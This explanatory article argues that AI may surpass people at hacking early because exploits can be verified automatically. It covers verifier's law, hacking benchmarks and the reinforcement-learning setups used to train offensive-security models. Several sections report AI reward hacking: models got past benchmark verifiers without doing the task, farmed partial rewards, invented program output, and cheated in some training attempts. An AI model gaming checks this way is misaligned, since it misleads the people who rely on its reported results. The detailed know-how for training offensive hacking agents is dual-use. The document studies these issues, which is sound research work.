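# Why hacking may be one of the first fields where AI surpasses people

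## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Some security specialists and AI researchers expect AI systems to become better at hacking than the best human hackers, and to do so earlier than in most other skills that could cause serious harm. They expect this because a computer can check within seconds whether a break-in worked, without human help and thousands of times a day, and AI models currently improve fastest when trained on tasks that can be checked this way. People in the field call a system superhuman when it does better than the best human specialists, but the term is only meaningful for a specific task under specific conditions. A system could beat every specialist at finding flaws in a program on a test machine and still be clumsy at breaking into a bank's live network.

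### What hackers do

Breaking into a computer system takes several kinds of work, including finding a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. These flaws tend to be in odd places. Thomas Ptacek, who looked for them professionally for 15 years, describes in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) how researchers trace outside data through a program until it reaches some neglected component, such as the code that draws fonts. The most sought-after vulnerabilities are zero-days, which are unknown to the people who could fix them.

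A flaw is of little use until someone turns it into an exploit, a working method of using it. Many flaws let an outsider crash a program, which is a nuisance, but getting the program to run the outsider's own commands can take a series of further steps to get past several layers of protection.

In the intrusion itself, the hacker then enters a network, moves from one machine to others, keeps a way back in and achieves the operation's goal, which for a spy is copying data out. Defenders are watching, so the hacker also needs evasion, which means acting on the network without their noticing. Sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

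### Training by trial and score

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon and chief AI officer of the security company Bugcrowd, gives a simple example in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026). Engineers take a toy program that they know crashes when it receives too much text. They place it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that they can reset to the same state before every attempt. The model can read files and run commands there before it submits one input. A separate program feeds that input to the toy program and scores the attempt 1 if the toy program crashes and 0 if it doesn't.

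The sandbox is the environment, the watching program is the verifier, and the 1 or 0 is the reward. Brumley insists on an actual run because models readily claim hacks they have not achieved.

Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts and three of them crash the program. The average reward is 3/16, or about 0.19. In a common version of the method, the algorithm subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, which leaves the three successes at about +0.81 and the thirteen failures at about −0.19. It then changes the model's internal numbers to make the choices behind the successes more likely and the choices behind the failures slightly less likely. This repeats over many rounds and many programs. But if all sixteen attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero, and the model learns nothing from the round. Difficult hacking tasks are prone to this problem because a sparse reward,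 one that comes only with final success, gives no credit to an attempt that got most of the way.

### Verifier's law

The claim about hacking rests on a general rule from the AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test.

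Verifier's law is Wei's claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in his sense:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: it takes a few seconds to check any given solution.
3. Scalable checking: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
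4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step provides a lot of signal. The number of steps depends on the speed and scale of checking. A five-second check can run 17,280 times a day on one machine, and a thousand machines can run it in parallel, whereas a week-long laboratory experiment gives 52 results a year per bench. The attempt itself also takes time, and for a long hacking task it will take far more time than the check. Noise reduces the signal in each step. If a verifier never errs, correct solutions score 1 on average and wrong ones 0. If it gives the wrong verdict one time in four, the averages become 0.75 and 0.25, which halves the difference the model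 can learn from. If it is wrong half the time, both averages are 0.5 and the model can't learn anything from them.

The crash test in Brumley's example more or less has the first four properties but lacks the fifth. Wei does not consider that disqualifying, because most AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) are also pass-or-fail, and averaging results over many problems gives a graded score.

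Wei uses "proportional" loosely, since verifiability has no unit and he gives no measured constant. His evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved them. He also points out that a hard-to-check benchmark would have struggled to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The explanation about training steps and signal supports the claim more than the track record does.

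People can also make work easier to check. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and a good set of tests for a piece of code. Somebody prepares these once, and after that each check takes almost no effort. The engineers in Brumley's example did the same when they reproduced the crash themselves before showing the program to a model. How verifiable a field is therefore depends partly on how much preparation people are willing to do.

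### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case for hacking runs like this:

1. Developers can train AI more easily on tasks that a machine can check quickly and automatically.
2. Hacking is such a task.
3. Persuasion, laboratory science and robotics are such tasks to a lesser degree.
4. Therefore AI will reach a superhuman level at hacking earlier than at persuasion, laboratory science or robotics.

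Ease of training alone does not determine when AI will surpass people in a field. The conclusion also depends on AI starting at roughly the same level in each field, developers putting comparable effort into each, and the best humans being about equally hard to beat.

AI probably has a head start in hacking compared with other fields. Ptacek's explanation of why AI is good at finding flaws starts with what a leading model has learned before it practises hacking, which includes vast amounts of source code and the documented families of bugs that exploit writers build on. If he is right, AI could surpass people at hacking early even if verifier's law were only weakly true, so an early success there would be weaker evidence for the law than it seems.

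AI companies also put more effort into some fields than others. Beren Millidge's *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) discusses an Anthropic model whose hacking ability rose sharply. He thinks that current models have a lot of unused capacity, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brings it out quickly wherever a company concentrates. By his account, this happened in 2025 for mathematics and programming contests and for software engineering, and Anthropic turned to cybersecurity next. He speculates that the company had a head start because it already had hacking environments from safety tests of its own models. If he is right, AI can improve quickly in fields where results can be checked, and companies choose which of those fields to work on first.

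The third step leaves out mathematics for a related reason. Machines can check many mathematical answers too, so the argument supports expecting hacking to be among the first fields where AI surpasses people, but not expecting it to come before mathematics.

A good verifier also helps after training is over. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) makes the point that an attacker who can tell success from failure can use more computing power to make further attempts and keep whatever works. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, fifty attempts would give a 92 percent chance of at least one success. The real gain is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but a persuader or chemist who cannot quickly recognise a success gains much less from repeated attempts.

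### Who makes the case

In his January 2026 post *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Sean Heelan describes an experiment in which his agents, built on two commercial models, wrote more than 40 exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He concludes that the computing a group can pay for, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its hacking. This can happen only with tasks where an agent can search for solutions without human help and check them with a verifier that is accurate, fast and automatic. Heelan calls exploit development "the ideal case".

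Heelan is more cautious about the rest of an operation. An agent can look for an exploit offline, on its own copy of the software, and fail any number of times. Getting in, moving around, keeping access and stealing data all require some searching inside the live network, where one wrong action can get the agent thrown out permanently. Heelan says he learned less about these tasks from his experiments, though he would be surprised if they proved impossible. The second step of the argument is therefore well supported for finding flaws and writing exploits, but much less so for the intrusion itself.

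Ptacek goes further on timing. In March 2026, he predicted that within months a large share of serious vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days. "You can't design a better problem for an LLM agent than exploitation research," he writes, partly because a test can show whether an exploit works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarises the explanation as built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. Ptacek put the idea to veteran researchers, and none disputed the direction. But one expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even after flaws become easy to find, and another doubted that agents could recover the many techniques that nobody has written down. Ptacek grants that this leaves room for humans at the very top of the field, so he is predicting that AI will replace most human vulnerability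 research, not that it will surpass the best researchers.

Brumley makes a narrower claim, that hacking suits reinforcement learning (RL) because many of its stages have an observable success condition. He has a commercial interest in this, since by his account he supplies some partner companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. Xiaomi, which had no environments to sell, gave much the same assessment in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). It trained agents to reproduce known bugs and described the task as "well suited to RL at scale", with tens of thousands of confirmed cases to draw on.

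Heelan, Ptacek and Brumley all argue that results in hacking are unusually easy to check, but none of them compares hacking with persuasion or robotics. That comparison comes from Wei, who attributes AI's slower progress in the physical world to slower iteration, and from people who explicitly apply his law to security, such as Sergej Epp in *Winning the AI Cyber Race*. The four-step argument combines ideas from all of these writers, and people who know hacking have given the least attention to its third step.

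### Early compared with what?

"Early" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different. It can mean earlier than other dangerous skills, which is the sense used in the four steps above. It can mean earlier than general superhuman ability, so that AI would surpass people at hacking while still being worse than them at a lot of other work. Or it can mean before defenders are ready.

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) names the idea of an AI that is superhuman at hacking but otherwise ordinary. It defines cybersecurity superintelligence as a threshold at which AI surpasses the best humans across virtually all hacking disciplines, in all industries and under real-world constraints. This definition is so demanding that a system could be superhuman at writing exploits for years without meeting it. The paper's argument does not rely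 on checkability. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools.

Romeo Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expects no such gap. He assumes that hacking skill is highly correlated with AI's ability to speed up AI research, and projects one from the other. In his forecast, AI doubles the pace of AI research by December 2026 and can do half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person team 5 hours. By August 2027, it multiplies that pace by 25 and can do half of the 400-hour tasks. His near-term figures have held up reasonably well. For the end of 2025 he forecast a score of 80 percent on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks (puzzles solved by retrieving a secret string from a target system), and Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* puts the top score that November at 82 percent.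 But his projection uses the link to research speed only after models have exhausted Cybench, so the match is not evidence that hacking and research ability rise together.

Whether defenders will be ready is a separate question, and an AI that hacked only as well as a decent professional, at a tiny fraction of the price, would already cause them trouble. Ptacek gives the example of a router or printer in a regional bank or hospital. Elite hackers never bothered with such devices, and patching one means that someone has to drive there and push a button. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to gain first for similar reasons. AI readily speeds up the search for flaws and the writing of deceptive messages, but monitoring, sorting real alarms from false ones and installing patches involve many teams and systems, and haste can break things. The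 National Academies report adds that the advantage could pass to defenders in the longer run, since they can see their own systems better than any attacker can.

Checkability may feed this imbalance too. The blogger hsaghir (2026), in *verification asymmetry*, observes that defence lacks attack's ready-made way to check success, since an attacker knows when it has got in, while a defender who sees nothing cannot tell whether it missed an attack. Training an attacking and a defending agent against each other might fix some of this, because the attacker's record shows what the defender should have caught. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues dispute that AI favours attackers at all. They cite an experiment led by one of them, Francesco Balassone, in which attackers had no statistical advantage when the defenders also used AI. It is an open question whether the defenders of the bank with the forgotten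 printer will be using AI.

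## How a successful hack is checked by machine

The second step of the argument is that a machine can quickly check whether a hack worked. How true this is depends on the verifier. Developers mostly use one of four verifiers, which test different things and fail in different ways: a secret string that only an intruder could read, proof of administrator rights, a report that the program crashed, or a comparison between the old program and its repaired version.

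### Flags and administrator rights

The designers of a task put a secret string, or flag, where a legitimate user can't read it, and the verifier passes an attempt if the agent submits the same string. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks built this way from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the core, or kernel, of Linux. The agent gets an input that triggers a known flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. The environment generates a new flag each time, so a model can't have memorised it.

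Comparing flags almost never gives a wrong result, but a captured flag shows only that the agent got in, possibly through a different flaw from the intended one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used the intended flaw for 120. Usually the agent had found an easier flaw nearby, but occasionally it decided that the given flaw was a dead end and searched elsewhere. Flags captured through other flaws are errors for a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, but hardly so for someone training an AI to hack, since the agent did break in.

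Wang and colleagues had language models read the record of each run to separate the two cases. On 58 runs that human experts had labelled, one model agreed with the experts on all 58 and another on 56. On a larger set of 313 runs, the two models disagreed on 19, and people settled those.

On Linux, a process can run as administrator inside an isolated environment without having administrator rights outside it, so a verifier that checked only the process's identity would pass failed attempts. The kernel tasks therefore keep the flag on a storage device that even such a process cannot read. An agent that reads it must have gained power over the kernel itself. This check can still fail a good exploit, because many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker doesn't fully control, and an exploit may work on one run but not on the next.

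### Crash reports

A model that is learning to find flaws needs a different verifier, because it has not broken into anything yet. In Brumley's toy example, the verifier checked for a crash. For real software, developers add a sanitizer, a tool that monitors a running program and reports memory errors with their type and location. An attempt passes if the sanitizer reports an error. Because the sanitizer stops the program at the first error, it can't be used to judge exploits, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild their programs without it.

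This check takes far less time than the search that comes before it. Fuzzers, which feed a program altered inputs until something breaks, take a median of 324 days to reveal flaws in real open-source projects, according to *CyberGym* (2025). Running the one input that finally works takes a moment. The check's weakness is that any crash passes, including one unrelated to the flaw in the task.

### The old program against the patched one

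The CyberGym benchmark checks an agent's input by running it on versions of a program from before and after its maintainers fixed a flaw. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks, and in the main setting the agent gets the program's source code and a description of the flaw. The input passes if the sanitizer reports a crash in the old version and none in the new one. The idea is that if the fix stops the crash, the flaw must have caused it.

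This check can go wrong in two ways. The newer version may also repair unrelated flaws, so an input that triggers one of those flaws can pass. Or the fix may be incomplete, in which case a correct input crashes both versions and fails.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) looked for both errors in a full run by the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The test passed the model on 1,286 of 1,507 tasks, or 85.3 percent. Tracing the crashes to their causes showed that 89 of the passes came from a different flaw and 10 lacked enough evidence to judge. Removing these left 78.8 percent. In one task about HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, the flaw was in the code for one kind of font table. The agent's input contained no such table and crashed another part of the library. It passed because the newer version happened to repair that part too.

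The test accepted 89 of the 213 submitted inputs that triggered a different flaw, or 42 percent, although these errors made up only about 7 percent of its 1,286 passes. It also accepted 1,187 of the 1,207 inputs that triggered the right flaw, or 98 percent. If the test were used as a reward, the average would be 0.98 for the right crash and 0.42 for a wrong one. That gap is over 40 percent smaller than the one a perfect test would give the model to learn from. These figures are provisional because they come from a single run, and a language model made nearly all the wrong-flaw verdicts without independent checking.

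### How Xiaomi trains on crashes

*MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi chose a verifier for its bug-reproduction training, in which the agent has to write an input that triggers a known bug. The verdicts have to be accurate and the same every time, and producing them has to take little compute. Xiaomi has tens of thousands of confirmed cases from OSS-Fuzz, a service Google started in 2016 to run fuzzers continuously against open-source projects. No other kind of security task offers nearly as many. OSS-Fuzz archives each crash with the input that caused it and the affected version of the program, which is most of what a training task needs.

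For each bug, Xiaomi's engineers fetch the source code of the version in which the bug was reported and compile it with a small program that feeds it test data. The agent gets the source and the compiled program, so it can run the program under a debugger and inspect its memory, as a human researcher would.

Complex C and C++ programs have dozens of crashes that are easy to trigger, and a model rewarded for any of them could ignore the bug in the task. Xiaomi rejects the patched-program test because of the two errors above. It also rejects language-model judges because their verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

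The judges in ExploitGym had a good record, but training requires far more verdicts. Each of Xiaomi's training steps uses 1,568 tasks, with sixteen attempts at each. About 1,000 of those attempts are hacking attempts, since 4 percent of the tasks are in cybersecurity. If two judges disagreed as often as they did in ExploitGym, people would have to settle about 60 cases at every step.

Under Xiaomi's own rule, an input passes only if its crash matches the original sanitizer report in both the type of error and the innermost of the project's own functions in the chain of calls that led to the crash. For example, if the original report gives a heap buffer overflow (reading or writing past the end of a reserved block of memory) in a function called *read_header*, an overflow in another function fails, and so does a different kind of error in *read_header*. The task description gives the exact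 error type and function from the same report, so the agent knows what the verifier checks. Xiaomi found that CyberGym's descriptions, which a language model wrote, were often too vague and sometimes wrong.

The rule also makes mistakes, because one flaw can crash a program in several ways. Ding and Wu describe a program that failed to reject negative lengths. In one run it ran out of memory, and in another the sanitizer reported a negative size. A rule that compares error types would treat these as two bugs. When Ding and Wu used a stricter rule that required the error type and the three innermost functions to match, 405 of the 1,187 correct passes failed it. Xiaomi's rule should reject fewer correct passes, since it compares only one function and the agent is told which one, but Xiaomi gives no error rate. Xiaomi's rule would also count two different flaws as one if they were of the same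 type and in the same function.

Brumley points out that the hint also removes much of the search, because the model can read the named function instead of investigating a whole program. This narrower task is part of what makes Xiaomi's verifier precise, but it means the model practises triggering flaws much more than finding them.

Xiaomi reports these cybersecurity scores, in percent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison where it gives a figure:

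| Benchmark | Skill tested | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (corrected) | reproducing bugs | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Xiaomi's in-house test | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | reproducing complex bugs | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | stages of an exploit | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | complete exploits | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

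Flash, the smaller of the two new models, matches Pro on CyberGym but solves only a third as many ExploitGym tasks. Evidently, a model's ability to cause the right crash is a poor predictor of its ability to exploit that crash. The CyberGym scores can't be compared with other companies' scores because Xiaomi first repaired the benchmark's faulty tasks using its own method. The improvement over the older model also reflects all of the retraining, most of which was on coding.

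An experiment with a small model better isolates the effect of hacking practice. Xiaomi used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 bug-reproduction tasks to train a 9-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on examples from its larger models. The model's score on similar tasks rose from 31.3 to 47.0 percent. Academic studies of such training have also found gains.

### What a crash reward misses

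Brumley thinks rewarding crashes is a reasonable start but not enough, partly because real programs contain several flaws, some of them unknown to the people who set the task. If every crash earns the same reward, a model can keep triggering the easiest one. If the grader's answer key lists only one bug, a model that finds a different one gets no reward.

Even carefully prepared programs can contain flaws that their makers don't know about. Brumley reports that this was true of half of the hand-made programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. He puts the cost of designing that contest at $60 million. In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 18 unintended flaws.

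His alternative is to ask the agent to audit the whole program without telling it how many bugs there are, if any. The agent can submit any number of inputs. The grader runs each one, groups those that trigger the same bug, and adds any new bug to its answer key. It then computes recall, the share of the bugs in the key that the agent found, and precision, the share of the agent's submissions that were valid.

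Suppose the key starts with three bugs and the agent submits four inputs. Two trigger the same known bug, one triggers a bug that nobody had noticed, and one does nothing. The key grows to four bugs, of which the agent found two, so recall is 0.5. Three of the four inputs triggered a bug, so precision is 0.75 if duplicates count as valid. Brumley says that the two measures multiply, which would give 0.375 here, though he doesn't give a full formula. Deciding which crashes share a cause is difficult. His graders compare the chains of function calls, but as the negative-length case shows, this can count one bug as two.

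Brumley's other reason is that a crash is only the first stage of an exploit. He helped build ExploitBench, which divides the work of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 capabilities, from triggering the flaw to running the attacker's own code. By his account, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi never got as far as running code, but they triggered about half of the 41 flaws in the test, so a reward for crashes would have scored them as fairly good hackers.

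### Verifiers that pass the wrong thing

An automatic check can also pass an attempt that didn't do the task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents do computer work by typing commands. They told three leading models to get past each task's verifier without doing the task, and did not show them the verifier's code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set, they succeeded on 13 of 89. A language-model judge removed the runs in which a model had done the work, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked 49 of the remaining tasks by hand.

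The models were told to look for shortcuts, so 16 percent is not the rate at which training would go wrong by accident. But reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, and a stronger model might get past more of the checks.

Few of these were hacking tasks, and a flag behind a real barrier should be harder to get around than a script that looks for signs of finished work. But a verifier is also software, and hacking practice builds skill at finding flaws in software. Developers training a strong hacker therefore have more reason than most to worry about their verifiers.

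Developers can repair flawed verifiers. Zhong and colleagues repeatedly had one model attack a verifier, a second patch it and a third confirm that honest solutions still passed. On a benchmark whose tasks all share one verifier, this cut the success rate of publicly known tricks from 62 percent to zero. On Terminal-Bench, where the checks vary from task to task, the rate fell only from 50 to 39 percent. Xiaomi had an agent search its coding environments for similar flaws until the agent found no more. Xiaomi still confirmed some cheating during training, in fewer than 2 percent of attempts.

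### Why attack is easier to check than defence

A single working exploit proves that a program has a flaw. Calling a program secure means claiming that no possible input will do harm. Even a program that accepts only 16 bytes has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 10^22 years.

Fernando Montenegro, an analyst at the Futurum Group, thinks AI's first successes in security came in attack because a successful exploit proves that a system is vulnerable, while a failed one doesn't prove that it is safe. In *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026), he writes that he doesn't expect better models to close the gap between attack and defense, because each improvement is easier to apply to work that can be graded.

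Defenders can run the attacker's checks on their own software by having an agent search for flaws, confirm each one with a crash or an exploit, repair it and search again. This removes real flaws but doesn't establish that none remain, since an agent that stops finding flaws may have reached the limit of its skill. Repairs also lag behind discovery. Montenegro notes that when Anthropic reported on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in widely used software, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

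A patch for a known flaw is the easiest defensive work to check. The verifier runs the known exploit against the patched program, where it should fail, and then runs the program's ordinary tests, which should still pass. Developers can create many such tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 in which an agent must find a flaw, prove it with an input that triggers it, and write the patch. Montenegro also lists network segmentation as easy to check. It divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the others, and a team can test directly whether one machine can reach another.

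A patch can stop the known exploit without fixing the flaw. In 178 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, Ding and Wu judged that the maintainers' fix had left another route to the same flaw. In rawspeed, a library that reads raw photographs, a fix added a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but not to the code for green ones, and a later change covered both. Most of these judgments come from reading the code without running it, so some may be wrong.

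A mathematical proof can cover every input without trying each one, and a computer can check a finished proof quickly. Somebody still has to state exactly what the program must never do, and the proof doesn't cover any danger they left out.

### Hacking against Wei's five properties

On Wei's five properties, finding flaws and writing exploits do well on the first three, unevenly on the fourth and badly on the fifth:

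1. Objective truth: nobody can dispute a captured flag. Whether two crashes come from the same flaw is sometimes a matter of judgment.
2. Fast checking: a verdict usually takes seconds, but Mythos Preview's attempts in ExploitGym averaged 102 minutes, which is about 14 a day for each copy of the agent.
3. Scalable checking: developers can run as many identical sandboxes at once as they can pay for.
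4. Low noise: flags are very reliable evidence of a break-in, while the checks that try to identify a particular bug are noisier.
5. Continuous reward: the verdict is usually pass or fail.

The intrusion itself does worse, partly because nothing comparable checks whether the hacker went unnoticed.

Developers can give partial credit for each stage of a hack, as ExploitBench does in testing, but someone has to define the stages for each kind of target and write a check for each stage. Without partial credit, rewards are sparse, and Xiaomi's training drops any task on which all sixteen attempts fail.

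## How repeated practice turns those checks into skill

The argument starts from the claim that developers can train AI more easily on tasks that a machine can check quickly. If that holds for hacking, a model that practises against flags and other automatic checks should get better at it. Researchers at universities and Amazon have tried this on small models that anyone can download. The models improved in every case, though mostly at the kinds of task they had practised.

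### One training run

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to do one part of an intrusion. The model starts as an ordinary user of a Linux computer and has to gain administrator rights. It has 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

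For each attempt, a program sets up a new container (an isolated Linux system), plants a known security mistake in it, and chooses new usernames, passwords and file locations so that the model can't rely on memory. The model has 20 rounds in which to run commands, read the output and try passwords. A separate check then verifies whether it has gained administrator rights. Every success scores higher than every failure, a quick success earns a bonus of up to 0.1, and a model that fails to issue a usable command loses 0.05. After eight attempts at each task, the algorithm adjusts the model and the cycle repeats.

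The best version of the model came after 300 such adjustments, which took about 11.5 hours on four data-centre chips. Each adjustment used a batch of 80. If that means eight attempts at each of ten tasks, the model practised about 24,000 times, or roughly 50,000 times a day. At rental prices the chips cost $121, including an earlier stage in which the model studied examples but not the researchers' trial runs.

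A company can go faster by running many sandboxes at once. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 sandboxes and ten minutes per attempt, it would collect 144,000 scored attempts a day. A single sandbox would need more than two and a half years to produce that many. If people had to judge the attempts at five minutes each, one day's attempts would take 1,500 people a full eight-hour shift.

Buying more sandboxes helps only up to a point, because it lets the company base each adjustment on more attempts but doesn't make each attempt faster. If each adjustment has to wait for fresh ten-minute attempts, the company can make at most 144 adjustments a day. Normann and colleagues avoid part of the wait by starting new attempts while the chips are still working on the last adjustment, so the model learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

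The wait grows with the length of the task. If each attempt took the 102 minutes that Mythos Preview averaged in ExploitGym, 1,000 sandboxes would produce about 14,000 attempts a day but allow at most 14 adjustments in sequence.

### When almost every attempt fails

Scored attempts are of little use if they all score zero. If a hack has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, its chance of getting all ten right is (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 1,000 attempts have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000), and 3,000 attempts have about a 95 percent chance.

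The invented company, with its 144,000 attempts a day, would still get about 144 successes. But the algorithm compares attempts at the same task, and a group of sixteen attempts has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing a success. If the model is rewarded only for final success, it would learn nothing from more than 98 percent of the groups.

Starting with easier tasks can solve this problem. Suppose the company begins with three-step hacks. With the same 50 percent chance of success at each step, one attempt in eight succeeds, and 88 percent of groups contain at least one success. If this practice then raises the model's success rate at each step to 80 percent, a ten-step hack succeeds about one time in nine, 110 times as often as before, and 84 percent of groups contain a success. The calculation assumes that the steps of a long hack resemble those of a short one, which is doubtful if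 the long hack needs a technique that the short ones never use.

The company could also give a point for every completed step. An attempt with a 50% chance of success at each step completes one step on average, but some attempts complete three or four, so almost every group has better and worse attempts to compare. This reward works well only if the check for each step is reliable.

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to break badly designed ciphers. The model earned a reward of 1.0 for finding the flag, 0.5 if its code ran without an error, 0.2 for a properly formed request to run code and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. An attempt that ran irrelevant code and gave a wrong answer in the right format could collect 0.8. On hard puzzles, the flag reward came so rarely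 that models learned to collect the smaller rewards instead, and the researchers went back to training on easy puzzles only.

Even on the easy puzzles, the model learned the answer format faster than it learned to solve them. The share of answers in the right format rose from about 40 to nearly 80 percent within the first 50 adjustments, while the share of puzzles solved rose gradually from 10 to 30 percent over all 250. The model also tended to write a program, make up its output and base its answer on that without running the program, so the researchers added a penalty for doing so.

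The reward in Kong, Hu and colleagues' *Pentest-R1* (2025) has a similar weakness. An agent earns 1.0 for finding the flag, 0.1 for each command that runs and −0.1 for each that fails, with up to eight turns per attempt. Eight harmless commands that lead nowhere therefore earn 0.8. It is easy to check whether a command ran without an error, but a successful run is weak evidence that the agent is any closer to the flag.

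Normann and colleagues decided against rewarding intermediate progress because they had no reliable way to check it across different kinds of security mistakes. An earlier version of their training rewarded the model for looking around broadly before its first attack, but they later dropped this. They did test a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. It made the model faster at first, but the model also began trying familiar tricks before seeing any evidence that they would work.

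To make rewards less sparse during reinforcement learning, the small model first learned from examples. A larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved practice tasks, and the small model learned to imitate 2,000 of its successful attempts. When reinforcement learning started, the small model already succeeded on 76 percent of new practice tasks, so almost every group of eight attempts contained a success.

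*Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that do research, reports that long training runs tend to stall or collapse when rewards are sparse and hard to verify. Developers respond by estimating which decisions in an attempt mattered, or by turning failures into new tasks. Hacking has a firm check at the end of the task, which many kinds of research lack, but in the middle of a long task a hacking agent often gets no clearer feedback than a research agent does.

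### Where the practice tasks come from

Besides sandboxes, a developer needs many tasks to run in them. A company with only 658 tasks that made 144,000 attempts a day would repeat each task about 219 times a day, and the model could soon memorize the answers.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CTF-Dojo, a set of 658 ready-to-run capture-the-flag tasks. Hackers have competed on such puzzles for decades, but organisers usually keep the target systems running only for the event. Rebuilding a system from its files can take an expert an hour. The researchers took files from a public archive maintained at Arizona State University, had a language model write the setup instructions and finished the job in minutes. In three trials, 650 of the tasks worked every time.

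Two large open models then attempted the tasks, sometimes with hints from solutions that competitors had published. The researchers kept 486 of the models' 1,006 successful attempts, with at most two per task. These covered 274 tasks, less than half of the collection. The large models solved more tasks when the researchers varied details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts. Over four attempts per task, one of them went from 156 solved tasks to 217. Part of the gain came from luck, since a task misconfigured on one run might work on the next.

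The researchers then trained smaller models to imitate the 486 successful attempts. Other models had made those attempts, and the flag check only filtered out the failures, so this isn't reinforcement learning.

*Cyber-Zero*, a companion paper by Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), generated its examples without any running systems. The researchers collected 6,188 published solutions to 4,610 competition tasks and had a language model act out each one. One copy of the model played the hacker and typed commands. Another copy, which could see the published solution and the flag, played the computer and made up plausible output. It could also give a short hint when the hacker got stuck. The researchers kept the 9,464 attempts that ended with the right flag and passed checks on format and realism.

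Other groups generated their tasks with a program. Muzsai and colleagues had 5,000 practice puzzles, all variations on 50 types of cipher or similar weakness. Normann and colleagues could generate unlimited Linux systems, but only from ten families of security mistake. A generator can produce any number of tasks, but only of the kinds somebody has programmed. Neither group had anything like the tens of thousands of real bugs that Xiaomi had for *MiMo-V2.6*.

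### What the models gained

The studies measure success differently, so each row of this table compares a model only with its own starting point. Scores are percentages.

| Study | Parameters | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | 32 billion | imitating 486 real successes | 323 competition tasks, single attempts | 20.3 | 31.9 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | 32 billion | imitating 9,464 simulated successes | the same 323 tasks, single attempts | 20.3 | 33.4 |
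| Muzsai and colleagues | 8 billion | reinforcement learning on easy cipher puzzles | new easy puzzles, best of eight attempts | 10 or 35 | 88 |
| Kong and colleagues | 8 billion | reinforcement learning on expert solutions, then on live puzzles | AutoPenBench, 33 tasks, best of three | 3.0 | 24.2 |
| Kong and colleagues | 8 billion | the same | Cybench, 40 tasks, best of three | 7.5 | 15.0 |
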